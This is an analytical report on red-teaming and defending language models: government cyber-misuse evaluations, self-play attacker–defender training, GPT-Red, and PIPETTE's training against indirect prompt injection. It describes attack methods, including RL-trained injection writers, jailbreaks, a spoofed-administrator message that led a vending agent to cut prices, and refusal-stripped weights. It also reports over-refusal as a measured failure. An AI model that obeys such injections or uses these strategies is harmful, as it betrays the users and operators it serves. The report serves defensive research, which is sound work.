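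*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that Meta's published safeguards reduced several of the risks in its tests. That supports installing them, but the 1,000 attack prompts and the injections are static. A company that keeps adjusting its filter against the same prompts may end up with a filter that recognises little beyond them. It should keep some attacks out of the tuning and, after each repair, write new ones and measure benign utility. An iterative-adaptive red agent could supply the new attacks, but Purple Llama doesn't pair one with its filters.

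Little evidence shows how actively Meta still maintains the tools. The latest code change in the Ecosyste.ms copy dates from February 2025. SourcePulse's *PurpleLlama* lists a change within the previous week. That page is undated, but it calls the project one year old, so it dates from before December 2025. Meta's documentation still included Prompt Guard 2 in 2026, beside its newer Muse models. The tools are therefore still available, but this doesn't establish that Meta keeps training the filters on new attacks.

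### How open-weight models behave in 2026

The models that Bhatt and colleagues tested are now old, and newer tests show more mixed results for open-weight models. In September 2026, Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts on cyber misuse. The prompts cover eight attacker capabilities and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the highest violation rate, 44%, came from a single open-weight model. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

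Scale also has a more detailed scoring method, which addresses CyberSecEval's problem with honest security work. Graders first rate the user's request from the prompt alone, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent prompt look malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Together, the two ratings determine how serious the finding is. For example, a working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. The 44% comes from the simpler yes-or-no judgement, so it doesn't show how severe the violations were.

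Each of these prompts was a single message. Oathout and colleagues recommend also testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, because attackers use models that way. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested both uses. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

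GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed. But when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for a web browser's software, it never refused. A company that saw only the chat results would have had no warning of this. CAISI suggests that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when the user doesn't state a malicious purpose. The two tests differ in both wording and format, so they don't show how much of the difference in refusals came from letting the model act as an agent.

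An earlier CAISI evaluation gave much worse results for refusals in chat. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. The American models included gpt-oss, which also has open weights, so open weights alone don't explain the difference.

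The latest government evaluation of an open-weight model is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before Moonshot had released the weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a network. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The simulation gave it initial access and had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that it could break into a well-guarded company.

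CAISI also tested whether hostile instructions in emails, calendar events and documents could take over an agent, the type of attack in the invoice example. None of the 31 public attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated red agent to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The closed models had their developers' system-level safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran from downloaded weights without Z.ai's hosted service. The comparison is therefore partly between a model and a protected service, and it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would perform with an operator's own guards.

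CAISI warns that its refusal results show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts, because anyone who hosts the weights can remove the refusals. This limitation matters less for the hijacking results, because the supplier has to hijack the company's own, unaltered copy of the model.

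## AutoPT and Self-RedTeam: attackers and defenders that adapt to each other

With Purple Llama, someone has to update the filters manually using the test results. AutoPT (Autonomous Purple Teaming) is a design for software that would do this automatically and then attack the improved defence. Researchers at Yonsei and Sungkyunkwan universities in South Korea published it in December 2025 as part of a government-funded project. Self-RedTeam, released in June 2025 by researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford, is a training method in which attacker and defender learn at the same time. Its developers ran the full loop of attack and defence on five open-weight models, so it provides much better evidence than AutoPT of what such a loop can achieve.

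### How AutoPT would turn attacks into defences

In *Toward an Autonomous Purple Teaming Framework for Security and Safety*, Park, Kim and colleagues describe a cycle that starts with a red module. The module keeps a pool of candidate prompts, which may be empty at first, and chooses among them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that divides its attempts between prompts that have worked and kinds it has barely tried. It then varies the chosen prompt, for example by rewording it, spreading it over several conversation turns, or placing it in a retrieved document or an image. A judge model decides whether the attack succeeded, and successful prompts go back into the pool.

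The red module passes on each weakness as a "vulnerability embedding", a list of numbers that records how far the attack moved the model towards compliance, what happened inside the model, the type of risk, and the turn at which the attack worked. The defence could use these embeddings to group attacks that are worded differently but have a similar effect. However, the embeddings come partly from one model's internals, so an operator who changed models would probably have to collect them again.

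The blue module has three guards. The input guard checks each prompt for forbidden patterns and compares it with the recorded attacks. The internal guard monitors activity inside the model for signs that its refusal behaviour has changed, which could indicate a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on). The output guard uses small safety-trained models and other classifiers to check replies for unsafe or confidential content.

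When new records arrive, the blue module groups them, picks representative cases and trains its guards further. It then sends the updated guards and a description of the changes back to the red module, which resumes its search against the new defence. This feedback to the red module is the main advance on PurPaaS, whose blue agent only comments on attacks.

AutoPT's blue module would therefore filter traffic and retrain its defences, but it wouldn't restrict what the system can do. Park and colleagues consider an assistant with tools and company data, and they list credentials among the things to protect. However, none of the three guards, as they describe them, checks the commands the assistant issues. If the hostile invoice got past the input guard, the output guard would receive only a harmless summary, as Llama Guard would.

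### A score for how far an attack moves the model

When a judge marks 100 failed attacks as refusals, the red module has no information about which came closest to working. Park and colleagues use the Token Control Score to measure this. Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it calculates a raw score for every possible token, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to appear. The Token Control Score compares the raw scores at the start of the reply to the plain harmful request with those at the start of the reply to the disguised version.

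Let *r* be the raw score of the likeliest token that would begin a refusal, and *c* that of the likeliest token that would begin a compliant answer. Then

Token Control Score = (*r* before − *r* after) − (*c* before − *c* after).

Suppose the disguise lowers the refusal score from 12 to 7 and raises the compliance score from 5 to 9. The result is (12 − 7) − (5 − 9) = 5 + 4 = 9. Refusal led by 7 before the disguise, and compliance led by 2 afterwards. At ordinary settings, a lead of *d* corresponds to odds of *e*ᵈ to 1, so the odds went from about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the refusal token to about 7 to 1 in favour of the compliance token.

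A high score doesn't guarantee that an attack works. If the refusal token's lead had fallen from 20 to 11, the score would also be 9, but the model would still almost always begin with a refusal. The score also covers only the start of the reply, and a reply that begins by complying may contain nothing useful. The score can guide the search, but the tester still needs a judge to decide which attacks worked.

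Hosted services usually show customers only the finished reply, or raw scores for a few tokens. With a local model, the operator can read the raw scores for every token. A second version of the score divides the original by the size of a gradient, which measures how sensitive the original is to small changes in the model's last attention layer. Calculating the gradient requires the weights, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has.

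The score would be of little use for assessing the hostile invoice, because it measures how far an attack moves a model from refusal to compliance, and the assistant had no reason to refuse to summarise invoices.

### A fingerprint for altered weights

An operator who gets a model through an untrusted channel may receive altered weights. Park and colleagues propose a way to check for this. The model's owner leaves the model unchanged and trains a small add-on, with less than 0.1% of the model's parameters, so that the two together give known answers to a secret set of random-looking queries. To check a deployed copy, the verifier attaches the add-on, sends the same queries and counts the answers that are close enough to the expected ones. If the threshold were 95 out of 100, a copy that gave 60 such answers would fail.

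Park and colleagues claim that any modification of the weights breaks the fingerprint, but they report no measurements. A small change aimed at one topic might leave the answers to random queries unchanged, especially because the check tolerates near misses. A refusal-stripped copy would be an obvious test case. An operator who has the file and a trusted checksum of the original can detect a change more simply by comparing checksums. The fingerprint would be more useful to someone who can query a model but can't inspect its file.

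The fingerprint is one of two preliminary studies that Park and colleagues offer as evidence that AutoPT is feasible. The other is earlier work by two of them, which used the Token Control Score to guide a search for jailbreaks in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. They report a success rate of up to 95% with about half the queries of an earlier tool, which supports using the score to guide attacks on older models. However, the search produces jailbreaks and the fingerprint detects altered files, so neither study supplies input to the other. Park and colleagues report no measured run in which the blue module learned from an attack and the red module tried again.

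### One model plays both sides

Self-RedTeam does have such measurements. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train one model to play both attacker and defender. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward.

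Each round starts with a simple request, either harmful or harmless. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to look less suspicious or a harmless one to look more suspicious. As the defender, the same model answers the rewritten request without knowing how the attacker arrived at it. In both roles, the model can reason privately first. A judge model, WildGuard, then assesses whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

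The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's points are the defender's with the sign reversed. If each of the two parts were worth one point, the possible outcomes would include these:

| Rewritten request | Defender's reply | Defender's points | Attacker's points |
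|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful, harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 starting requests, half harmful and half harmless, from an existing collection. If all the requests were harmful, refusing everything would be a perfect strategy. With the even mix, a defender that refused everything would average 1 point per round in this example, while one that always responded correctly would average 2. The attacker gets a separate reward for preserving a request's original intent, since it could otherwise win by turning harmless requests into harmful ones. Both roles also earn points for keeping their reasoning in the required format.

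Liu and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of the game, in which a plain refusal scores zero. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, no prompt can push the defender's score below zero. This is because the attacker already uses the prompts that are worst for the defender, and the defender can always refuse them. A response counts as safe if the reward model gives it a score of at least zero, so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. They acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium, and their results confirm that it didn't.

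### What the training changed

The five models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of the same Llama model with its refusal behaviour removed. During the game, Liu and colleagues also trained them on ordinary conversations to preserve their general usefulness. The table shows some of the results. Its first two measures use disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the starting requests. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to GPT-4o's.

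| Model | Attack success rate, before → after | Disguised harmless prompts answered, before → after | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
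| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal-stripped | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

These are large improvements, and the Qwen models kept nearly all their usefulness. But even the best model in the table failed on about a fifth of the disguised harmful prompts. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95%, appears to come from undisguised harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, for which the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

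The refusal-stripped Llama improved the most, but it also began to refuse about one in five disguised harmless prompts, so its restored refusals were less selective than the original model's. Another training method, which Liu and colleagues tested for comparison, made Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly safe on harmful prompts, but the share of harmless questions the model answered on another benchmark, XSTest, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

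Iterative-adaptive attacks are a harder test. Self-RedTeam training cut the success rate of one such method, PAIR, against Qwen2.5 14B from 21.8% to 10.8%. The relative improvement was much smaller against X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns and whose success rate fell from 76% to 66%. The training used single messages, which may explain part of the difference. An operator whose assistant holds long conversations should therefore expect less protection than the single-message results suggest.

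When a judge supplies the rewards, the defender may learn to satisfy the judge rather than to be safe. Liu and colleagues partly address this risk by using different judges for the iterative-adaptive attacks, where success rates also fell. They also trained one model with a different judge and scored it with WildGuard, and it did slightly better on most measures. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from WildGuard's errors, though they could still reflect errors that the judges share.

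All of these tests are conversations in which the model has no document store or tools, so they measure model-level safety and don't show whether a trained model would still send the payroll file.

### Training both sides compared with training one

To test whether simultaneous training helps, Liu and colleagues also trained each side alone. An attacker trained against a fixed defender soon began to repeat itself. By their classification, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, often some version of a disinformation campaign, whatever the starting request. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks. As with the attacker trained alone, a repeated strategy appeared in PIPETTE, which trains on attacks in sequence.

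The defender trained alone learned from a fixed set of attacks. It became nearly perfect against those attacks but did worse than the self-play model on most benchmarks with new attacks. The reported 17.33% gain in safety for Qwen2.5 14B comes from this comparison, in which both versions also received the training on ordinary conversations.

The published results show that this figure is an average of relative changes over 11 safety benchmarks, not a fall of 17 percentage points in the attack success rate. Two of the benchmarks measure how often the model answers harmless requests. Recalculating the average from the rounded results gives 17.25%. On one benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 0.3% to 0.0%, which counts as a 100% improvement and contributes about 9 of the 17 points. The other ten benchmarks improved by an average of 9%.

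The largest gain in percentage points was on the disguised WildJailbreak prompts, where the attack success rate was 50.5% for the defender trained alone and 37.2% with self-play. Averaged over the six benchmarks that report an attack success rate, the rate was about 3 points lower with self-play. The self-play defender also answered slightly fewer disguised harmless prompts, 96.9% compared with 98.8% for the defender trained alone. Simultaneous training therefore helped here, mainly against one kind of prompt, but much less than one would expect from the 17.33% figure.

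The reason for the gain is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues attribute it to an attacker that keeps finding new attacks, but self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, and its 14B defender still matched or beat the full method on all six attack success rates. Private reasoning mattered more for Llama, which refused about half of the disguised harmless prompts without it. Varied attacks may still help, but these results don't show that they made the defender more robust.

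### Two separate models and the problem of repetition

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft researchers published in June, changes several parts of this design. Its method, AdvGRPO, uses one model as attacker and another as defender and updates them in turn. The attacker first trains alone, because otherwise the defender can easily beat weak attacks and learns little. AdvGRPO also replaces a single combined reward with separate judgements of harm, helpfulness and the quality of the attack prompt, so that one can't dominate the others.

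The defender was an open-weight Qwen2.5 7B. Before training, disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded against it 85.9% of the time. Training against a 7B attacker reduced this to 31.7%, and training against a 14B attacker to 21.2%. Training also made the defender more cautious with harmless prompts. It answered 99.2% of disguised harmless prompts before training, 95.6% after training against the 7B attacker, and 88.8% after training against the 14B attacker.

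Bullwinkel and colleagues report better safety than Self-RedTeam, but they took Self-RedTeam's results from a third paper's evaluation. In that evaluation, 36.6% of attacks from the DAN jailbreak set succeeded against Self-RedTeam's 7B model, while Liu and colleagues report 22.2%. The two methods need to be tested under identical conditions before they can be ranked. Evidence that the attacker's early training helps is also limited. Leaving it out raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, but this comes from three runs whose results varied widely.

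Some testers choose a refusal-stripped model as the red agent because an ordinary model may refuse to write attacks. Against GPT-4.1, a refusal-stripped Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on about 14% of the requests in the HarmBench test. Qwen2.5 14B succeeded on about 60% before it was trained as an attacker and 91% afterwards. The models differ in size and family, but the gap between them supports the conclusion of Bullwinkel and colleagues that removing refusals doesn't teach a model how to attack.

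AdvGRPO's attackers still settled on a narrow set of disguises. Two techniques for increasing variety did not solve the problem. They mainly made word choice less predictable, and an attacker can vary its words while using the same strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety is why their defender remained relatively weak against DAN, where the attack success rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%.

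In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to reward variety of strategy directly. They divide attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories and 10 styles, and the attacker earns more for attacks in cells it has rarely used. A defender that adapts to new attacks can also become vulnerable to old ones again, so they archive successful attacks and mix them into later training.

The method estimates how dangerous each archived attack still is as (1 + successes) / (2 + attempts). An attack that has worked once and failed once has an estimate of 2/4, or 50%, so a single lucky refusal is not enough to remove it. After a second failure, the estimate falls to 2/5, or 40%, and the method drops the attack because the estimate is below 45% after more than two attempts. Older results gradually lose weight because the defender that produced them has since changed. Yu and colleagues report better robustness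 to unfamiliar attacks for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Without training anything, an operator can use the same idea by rerunning old successful attacks after every repair.

### GPT-Red and hostile tool results

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the invoice attack. It describes a red agent that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. In the indirect form, the agent can change one tool result or a few unprotected files that another agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It can test an attack on the defender, see the result and revise the attack before submitting a final version. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task. The training therefore includes utility under attack, and a defender that abandoned the invoice summary at the first sign of an attack would lose points.

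GPT-Red trains against many defenders at once. Early versions of the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when trained against a single defender. Because the defenders are vulnerable to different attacks, the attacker has to look for each one's weaknesses. This is a different solution to the repetition seen in AdvGRPO, but it requires far more computing power. OpenAI used about as much for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models, which is far more than a company with one server has.

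OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time, but GPT-5.6 had the advantage of having trained on this attacker's work. Attacks written by people are a more independent check, and Wallace and colleagues report that none of those in the competition's dataset worked against GPT-5.6. The model did much worse on particularly strong attacks and scenarios that they had kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks.

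GPT-Red also attacked a real target, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by a language model. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to lower a price to $0.50, order an expensive item to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by making its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. More training might make the model harder to fool, but if the shop's software had checked the sender's account before changing a price, fooling the model would not have been enough to change it.

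Wallace and colleagues trained and measured only OpenAI models, so GPT-Red has no results for open-weight models. Self-RedTeam's five models and AdvGRPO's defender are open-weight, but their results concern harmful conversation. To find out whether self-play protects a local agent from hostile documents, an operator would therefore have to extrapolate from closed models or run the experiment.

### Restoring refusals to Gemma 4

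In November 2026, Skye and Eam tried a simpler kind of repair in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They gave an OpenAI coding agent a copy of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 12B with its refusal behaviour removed, and told it to make the model safer while keeping it useful. Using one server with a single graphics card, the agent spent 12 hours repeatedly writing example conversations, training the model on them and measuring the result. The agent did the retraining part of the blue side's work, but fixed questions took the place of an adaptive red agent.

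Each attempt started from the refusal-stripped model, so the agent could carry over lessons but not earlier training. It could use 338 development questions any number of times, but another 337 held-out questions became available only after it had committed to a final version. Both sets mixed harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, and a second OpenAI model graded every question three times. The agent chose a version trained on 1,098 different conversations.

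| Held-out result | Harmful assistance | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Google's official model | 26/663 (3.9%) | 8/348 (2.3%) |
| Refusal-stripped model | 470/663 (70.9%) | 0/348 (0%) |
| Repaired model | 1/663 (0.2%) | 25/348 (7.2%) |

The repaired model gave harmful help less often than Google's own version but refused harmless requests about three times as often. Skye and Eam had ruled out any version that raised needless refusals by more than five percentage points. The chosen version stayed within this limit on the development questions but exceeded it on the held-out ones.

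A held-out set is needed because an agent that tries many versions on the same questions tends to select one that was lucky on them. Suppose ten versions each refuse 7% of harmless requests in the long run, and the agent tests each on 116 such requests. Each version has about a 17% chance of a measured refusal rate below 5%. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten would fall below 5% is about 85%. New questions give a fairer estimate because the agent could not choose a version that happened to do well on them.

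The held-out sample is fairly small. With three gradings per question, the 348 judgements cover only 116 harmless requests, and the 25 needless refusals could come from as few as nine of them. A rough 95% confidence interval for the rate of needless refusals runs from 2.5% to 12%, so the true rate might still be below the limit. The fall in harmful assistance, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

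The held-out questions came from XSTest and StrongREJECT, the same two benchmarks as the development questions. They can reveal that the agent tuned the model to particular questions, but not that it tuned the model to the benchmarks' style. Skye and Eam recommend testing with entirely different kinds of scenario. They did not test the repaired model with jailbreaks or hostile documents. Its refusals might be easy to get past, and an operator would have to attack the model to find out.

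## PIPETTE: training an agent on the attacks found against it

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains open-weight agents to resist indirect prompt injections, using attacks that a red agent has found against the same model. The paper describes the method as purple teaming and calls its two halves PIPETTE-Red and PIPETTE-Blue. The self-play experiments also used open-weight models but dealt with harmful conversation, while OpenAI's work on hostile documents was on closed models.

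The agent has to ignore the hostile instruction and still use the rest of the document to finish the user's task, so refusal isn't enough, just as it isn't for GPT-Red's defenders.

He et al. used two existing red agents, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to test whether a more successful attacker produces a better-trained defender. This seems a natural assumption, because a more successful attacker exposes more of the defender's weaknesses.

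### Two red agents trained by reinforcement learning

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, built RL-Hammer from Llama 3.1 8B. For each attacker goal, such as sending a password to an outside address, the model writes eight versions of an injection. A program places each version in a tool result and scores it 1 if the target carries out the action and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the model more likely to write versions that score above their group's average.

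If a well-defended target rejects all eight versions, they all get the same score and the attacker learns nothing. Wen and colleagues therefore attack an easier target at the same time and give partial credit for beating only one of the two. This helped greatly against Meta-SecAlign 8B, a version of Llama that Meta trained to ignore instructions in tool results. The benchmark's original injections never worked on it, but RL-Hammer's worked 98% of the time.

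*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates the difference between static and trained attacks with an example. A user asks an agent to open a recipe page, which contains a request to transfer $500. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B ignored the benchmark's wording of that request but obeyed a version that RL-Hammer wrote after 20 passes through its training data.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of successes without using an easier target. It gives rare successes up to about five times their normal weight and rewards less predictable wording when the attacker starts to repeat itself. On 13 sets of question-answering and document tasks, a single PISmith attempt against Meta-SecAlign 8B worked 87% of the time, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer. With ten attempts, PISmith succeeded at least once on almost every task.

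### More successful attacks, but not a better defence

He and colleagues ran both red agents on 560 task pairs from the AgentDyn benchmark. Each pair combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were closer, at 27.32% and 25.18%.

He and colleagues then trained each model on the successful attacks in two ways. With imitation, the model learns to copy the actions it took when the same documents contained no attack. With reinforcement learning, it chooses its own actions and earns a point only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

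He and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 task pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks absent from the training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markup separating the parts of a chat. TAP and Genetic are iterative-adaptive attacks, in which a model rewrites each failed attempt, up to a limit of 250 attempts per pair for TAP and 248 for Genetic. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates. Its last column shows the result of training on the attacks PIPETTE-Red collected.

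| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced a weaker defender in three of the four settings, all except Qwen3 4B with imitation. However, each task pair accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and in three of the settings the results for the two red agents differ by only one or two pairs. The one large gap, 47.5% compared with 27.5%, is 19 pairs against 11, which is still not statistically significant by the usual standard.

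These results show that an attacker's success rate is a poor guide to its value for training, though they don't show that a more successful attacker makes training worse. PISmith broke about twice as many of Qwen's training tasks as RL-Hammer, but this helped Qwen resist at most one extra pair.

Imitation led to lower attack success rates than reinforcement learning in every comparison, but it also hurt performance on ordinary tasks more. Llama completed 40.21% of 97 ordinary tasks before training and 15.46% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from reduced capability, since a model that can't finish the user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's too.

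### Many wordings of a few strategies

He and colleagues suspect that both red agents found a few strategies and kept rewording them. Wen and colleagues had noticed this in RL-Hammer, where each training run tended to settle on one pattern that worked for almost any goal. An attacker could then discard the model and paste the pattern around a new goal. When Wen and colleagues added a reward for variety, the model changed the capitalization of the same attack or put an unrelated question in front of it. A defender that trains on thousands of such variants may learn to resist only one strategy.

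PIPETTE-Red therefore tries to measure strategy separately from wording. A small language model reads each successful attack and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Another model turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that similar meanings get similar lists. A method called dictionary learning then looks for 32 basic vectors, the strategy dictionary, from which it can approximately rebuild all the others:

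explanation vector ≈ *γ*₁*d*₁ + *γ*₂*d*₂ + … + *γ*₃₂*d*₃₂.

Here each *d* is a strategy in the dictionary and each *γ* is its weight. The method penalises large weights, so most are zero and each attack uses only a few strategies. One strategy is to claim that the user's task is already finished, and another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

When a new attack succeeds, the program finds the strategies that best rebuild its explanation. A larger language model then grades, from 1 to 5, how completely they account for the attack. Rescaling the grade to run from 0 to 1 gives the explainability score *E*, and

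coverage reward = success × (1 − *E*).

Suppose an attack works by claiming that the task is finished, and the dictionary already contains that strategy. Then *E* is 1 and the coverage reward is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, however original the wording. If an attack works by a strategy that the dictionary doesn't explain at all, *E* is 0 and the reward is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. A partly new attack with a grade of 3 has an *E* of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. A failed attack gets no reward, so the red agent can't increase its reward with nonsense that no strategy explains.

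The coverage reward matters most once attacks become easy. PIPETTE-Red writes six attacks at a time. If all six succeed, a reward for success alone would be the same for each, and the red agent would learn nothing from the group. If five repeat a known strategy and one is new, the coverage reward makes the new one more likely next time. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so an abandoned strategy doesn't count as new if the agent returns to it. DACE also rewards unfamiliar attacks, but sorts them into a grid of categories its developers fixed in advance.

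To check their explanation, He and colleagues built dictionaries from each red agent's attacks and measured how well these explained ChatInject, which none of the agents had seen. On Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the first few dozen steps. PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60. On Llama, RL-Hammer reached about 0.35 and PIPETTE-Red 0.77.

These scores depend on an automated grader that He and colleagues have not checked against human labels. PIPETTE-Red also learned from the grader's outputs, so it might have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. The success rates after training are better evidence, because AgentDojo's checks determine whether an attack worked. Against Qwen3 4B, PIPETTE-Red and PISmith broke almost the same share of training tasks, 70.54% and 68.75%, but PIPETTE-Red's attacks produced a much stronger defender with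 both training methods.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coverage reward, because PIPETTE-Red attacked 12 task pairs at each step and the other two agents attacked four. Over 250 steps, that is 3,000 visits to task pairs compared with 1,000, and a wider mix of tasks might itself improve the training data. He and colleagues acknowledge that the red agents differ in sampling and in the number of attacks collected, but they don't report a run of PIPETTE-Red with the same sampling and no coverage reward, which would separate the two explanations.

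### How PIPETTE-Blue trains the defender

PIPETTE-Blue trains the agent to make two checks in its reasoning before it acts. The first is whether the latest tool result contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect the task. The second is whether every planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. In the invoice example, the hidden text should fail the first check, and sending the payroll file should fail the second. Meta's AlignmentCheck makes a similar comparison with a separate model, whereas a PIPETTE agent checks itself.

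The agent learns this format from 384 demonstrations that the untrained model wrote when prompted to make the checks. Then 200 steps of reinforcement learning follow, in which another model scores the reasoning and a program scores the outcome:

outcome reward = user's task completed × (1 − attacker's task completed).

Both terms are 1 for yes and 0 for no. An assistant that delivers the summary and leaves the payroll file alone scores 1. It scores 0 if it sends the file, whether or not it delivers the summary, and also if it stops work at the suspicious invoice. A score of 0 doesn't show which of these mistakes the model made.

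PIPETTE-Blue therefore also gives feedback on individual tokens, using the exact location of the injection, which is available during training but not to a deployed agent. After the agent has acted, the program calculates how likely each of the agent's tokens would have been if a note had told it to ignore the injection, and if a note had told it to obey. The token reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

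Suppose the token that starts the file transfer has a probability of 2% after the note to ignore the injection and 60% after the note to obey it. Its reward is ln(0.02/0.60), or about −3.4. PIPETTE-Blue limits this to −2 and multiplies it by 0.1, so the token loses 0.2. A token that opens the next invoice, with a probability of 60% after the first note and 10% after the second, gains about 0.18. The method also subtracts the batch average, which is taken as zero here. The agent can learn that opening the next invoice was right even in an attempt where it later sent the file.

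He and colleagues added these parts one at a time on Qwen3 4B and tested the result with ChatInject.

| Training of Qwen3 4B | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the reasoning checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the token reward as well | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Most of the protection came from the outcome reward. The reasoning checks mainly helped the agent finish the user's work, which it did in about 48 more of the 420 attacked cases. The token reward raised benign utility by four tasks out of 97, which could be chance. All of these figures come from one static attack. He et al. report no iterative-adaptive test of the complete method on Qwen3 4B, so it is unclear whether the additions help against an attacker who adapts to them.

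### Results on four open-weight models

The next table gives results for the complete method. The first two measures come from running the Genetic search, the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, on the 40 AgentDojo pairs. Benign utility comes from the 97 ordinary tasks.

| Model | Attack success rate, before → after | Utility under attack, before → after | Benign utility, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
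| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% → 2.5% | 32.5% → 30.0% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% → 5.0% | 97.5% → 90.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% → 10.0% | 85.0% → 82.5% | 50.5% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | not reported | not reported | 61.9% → 64.9% |

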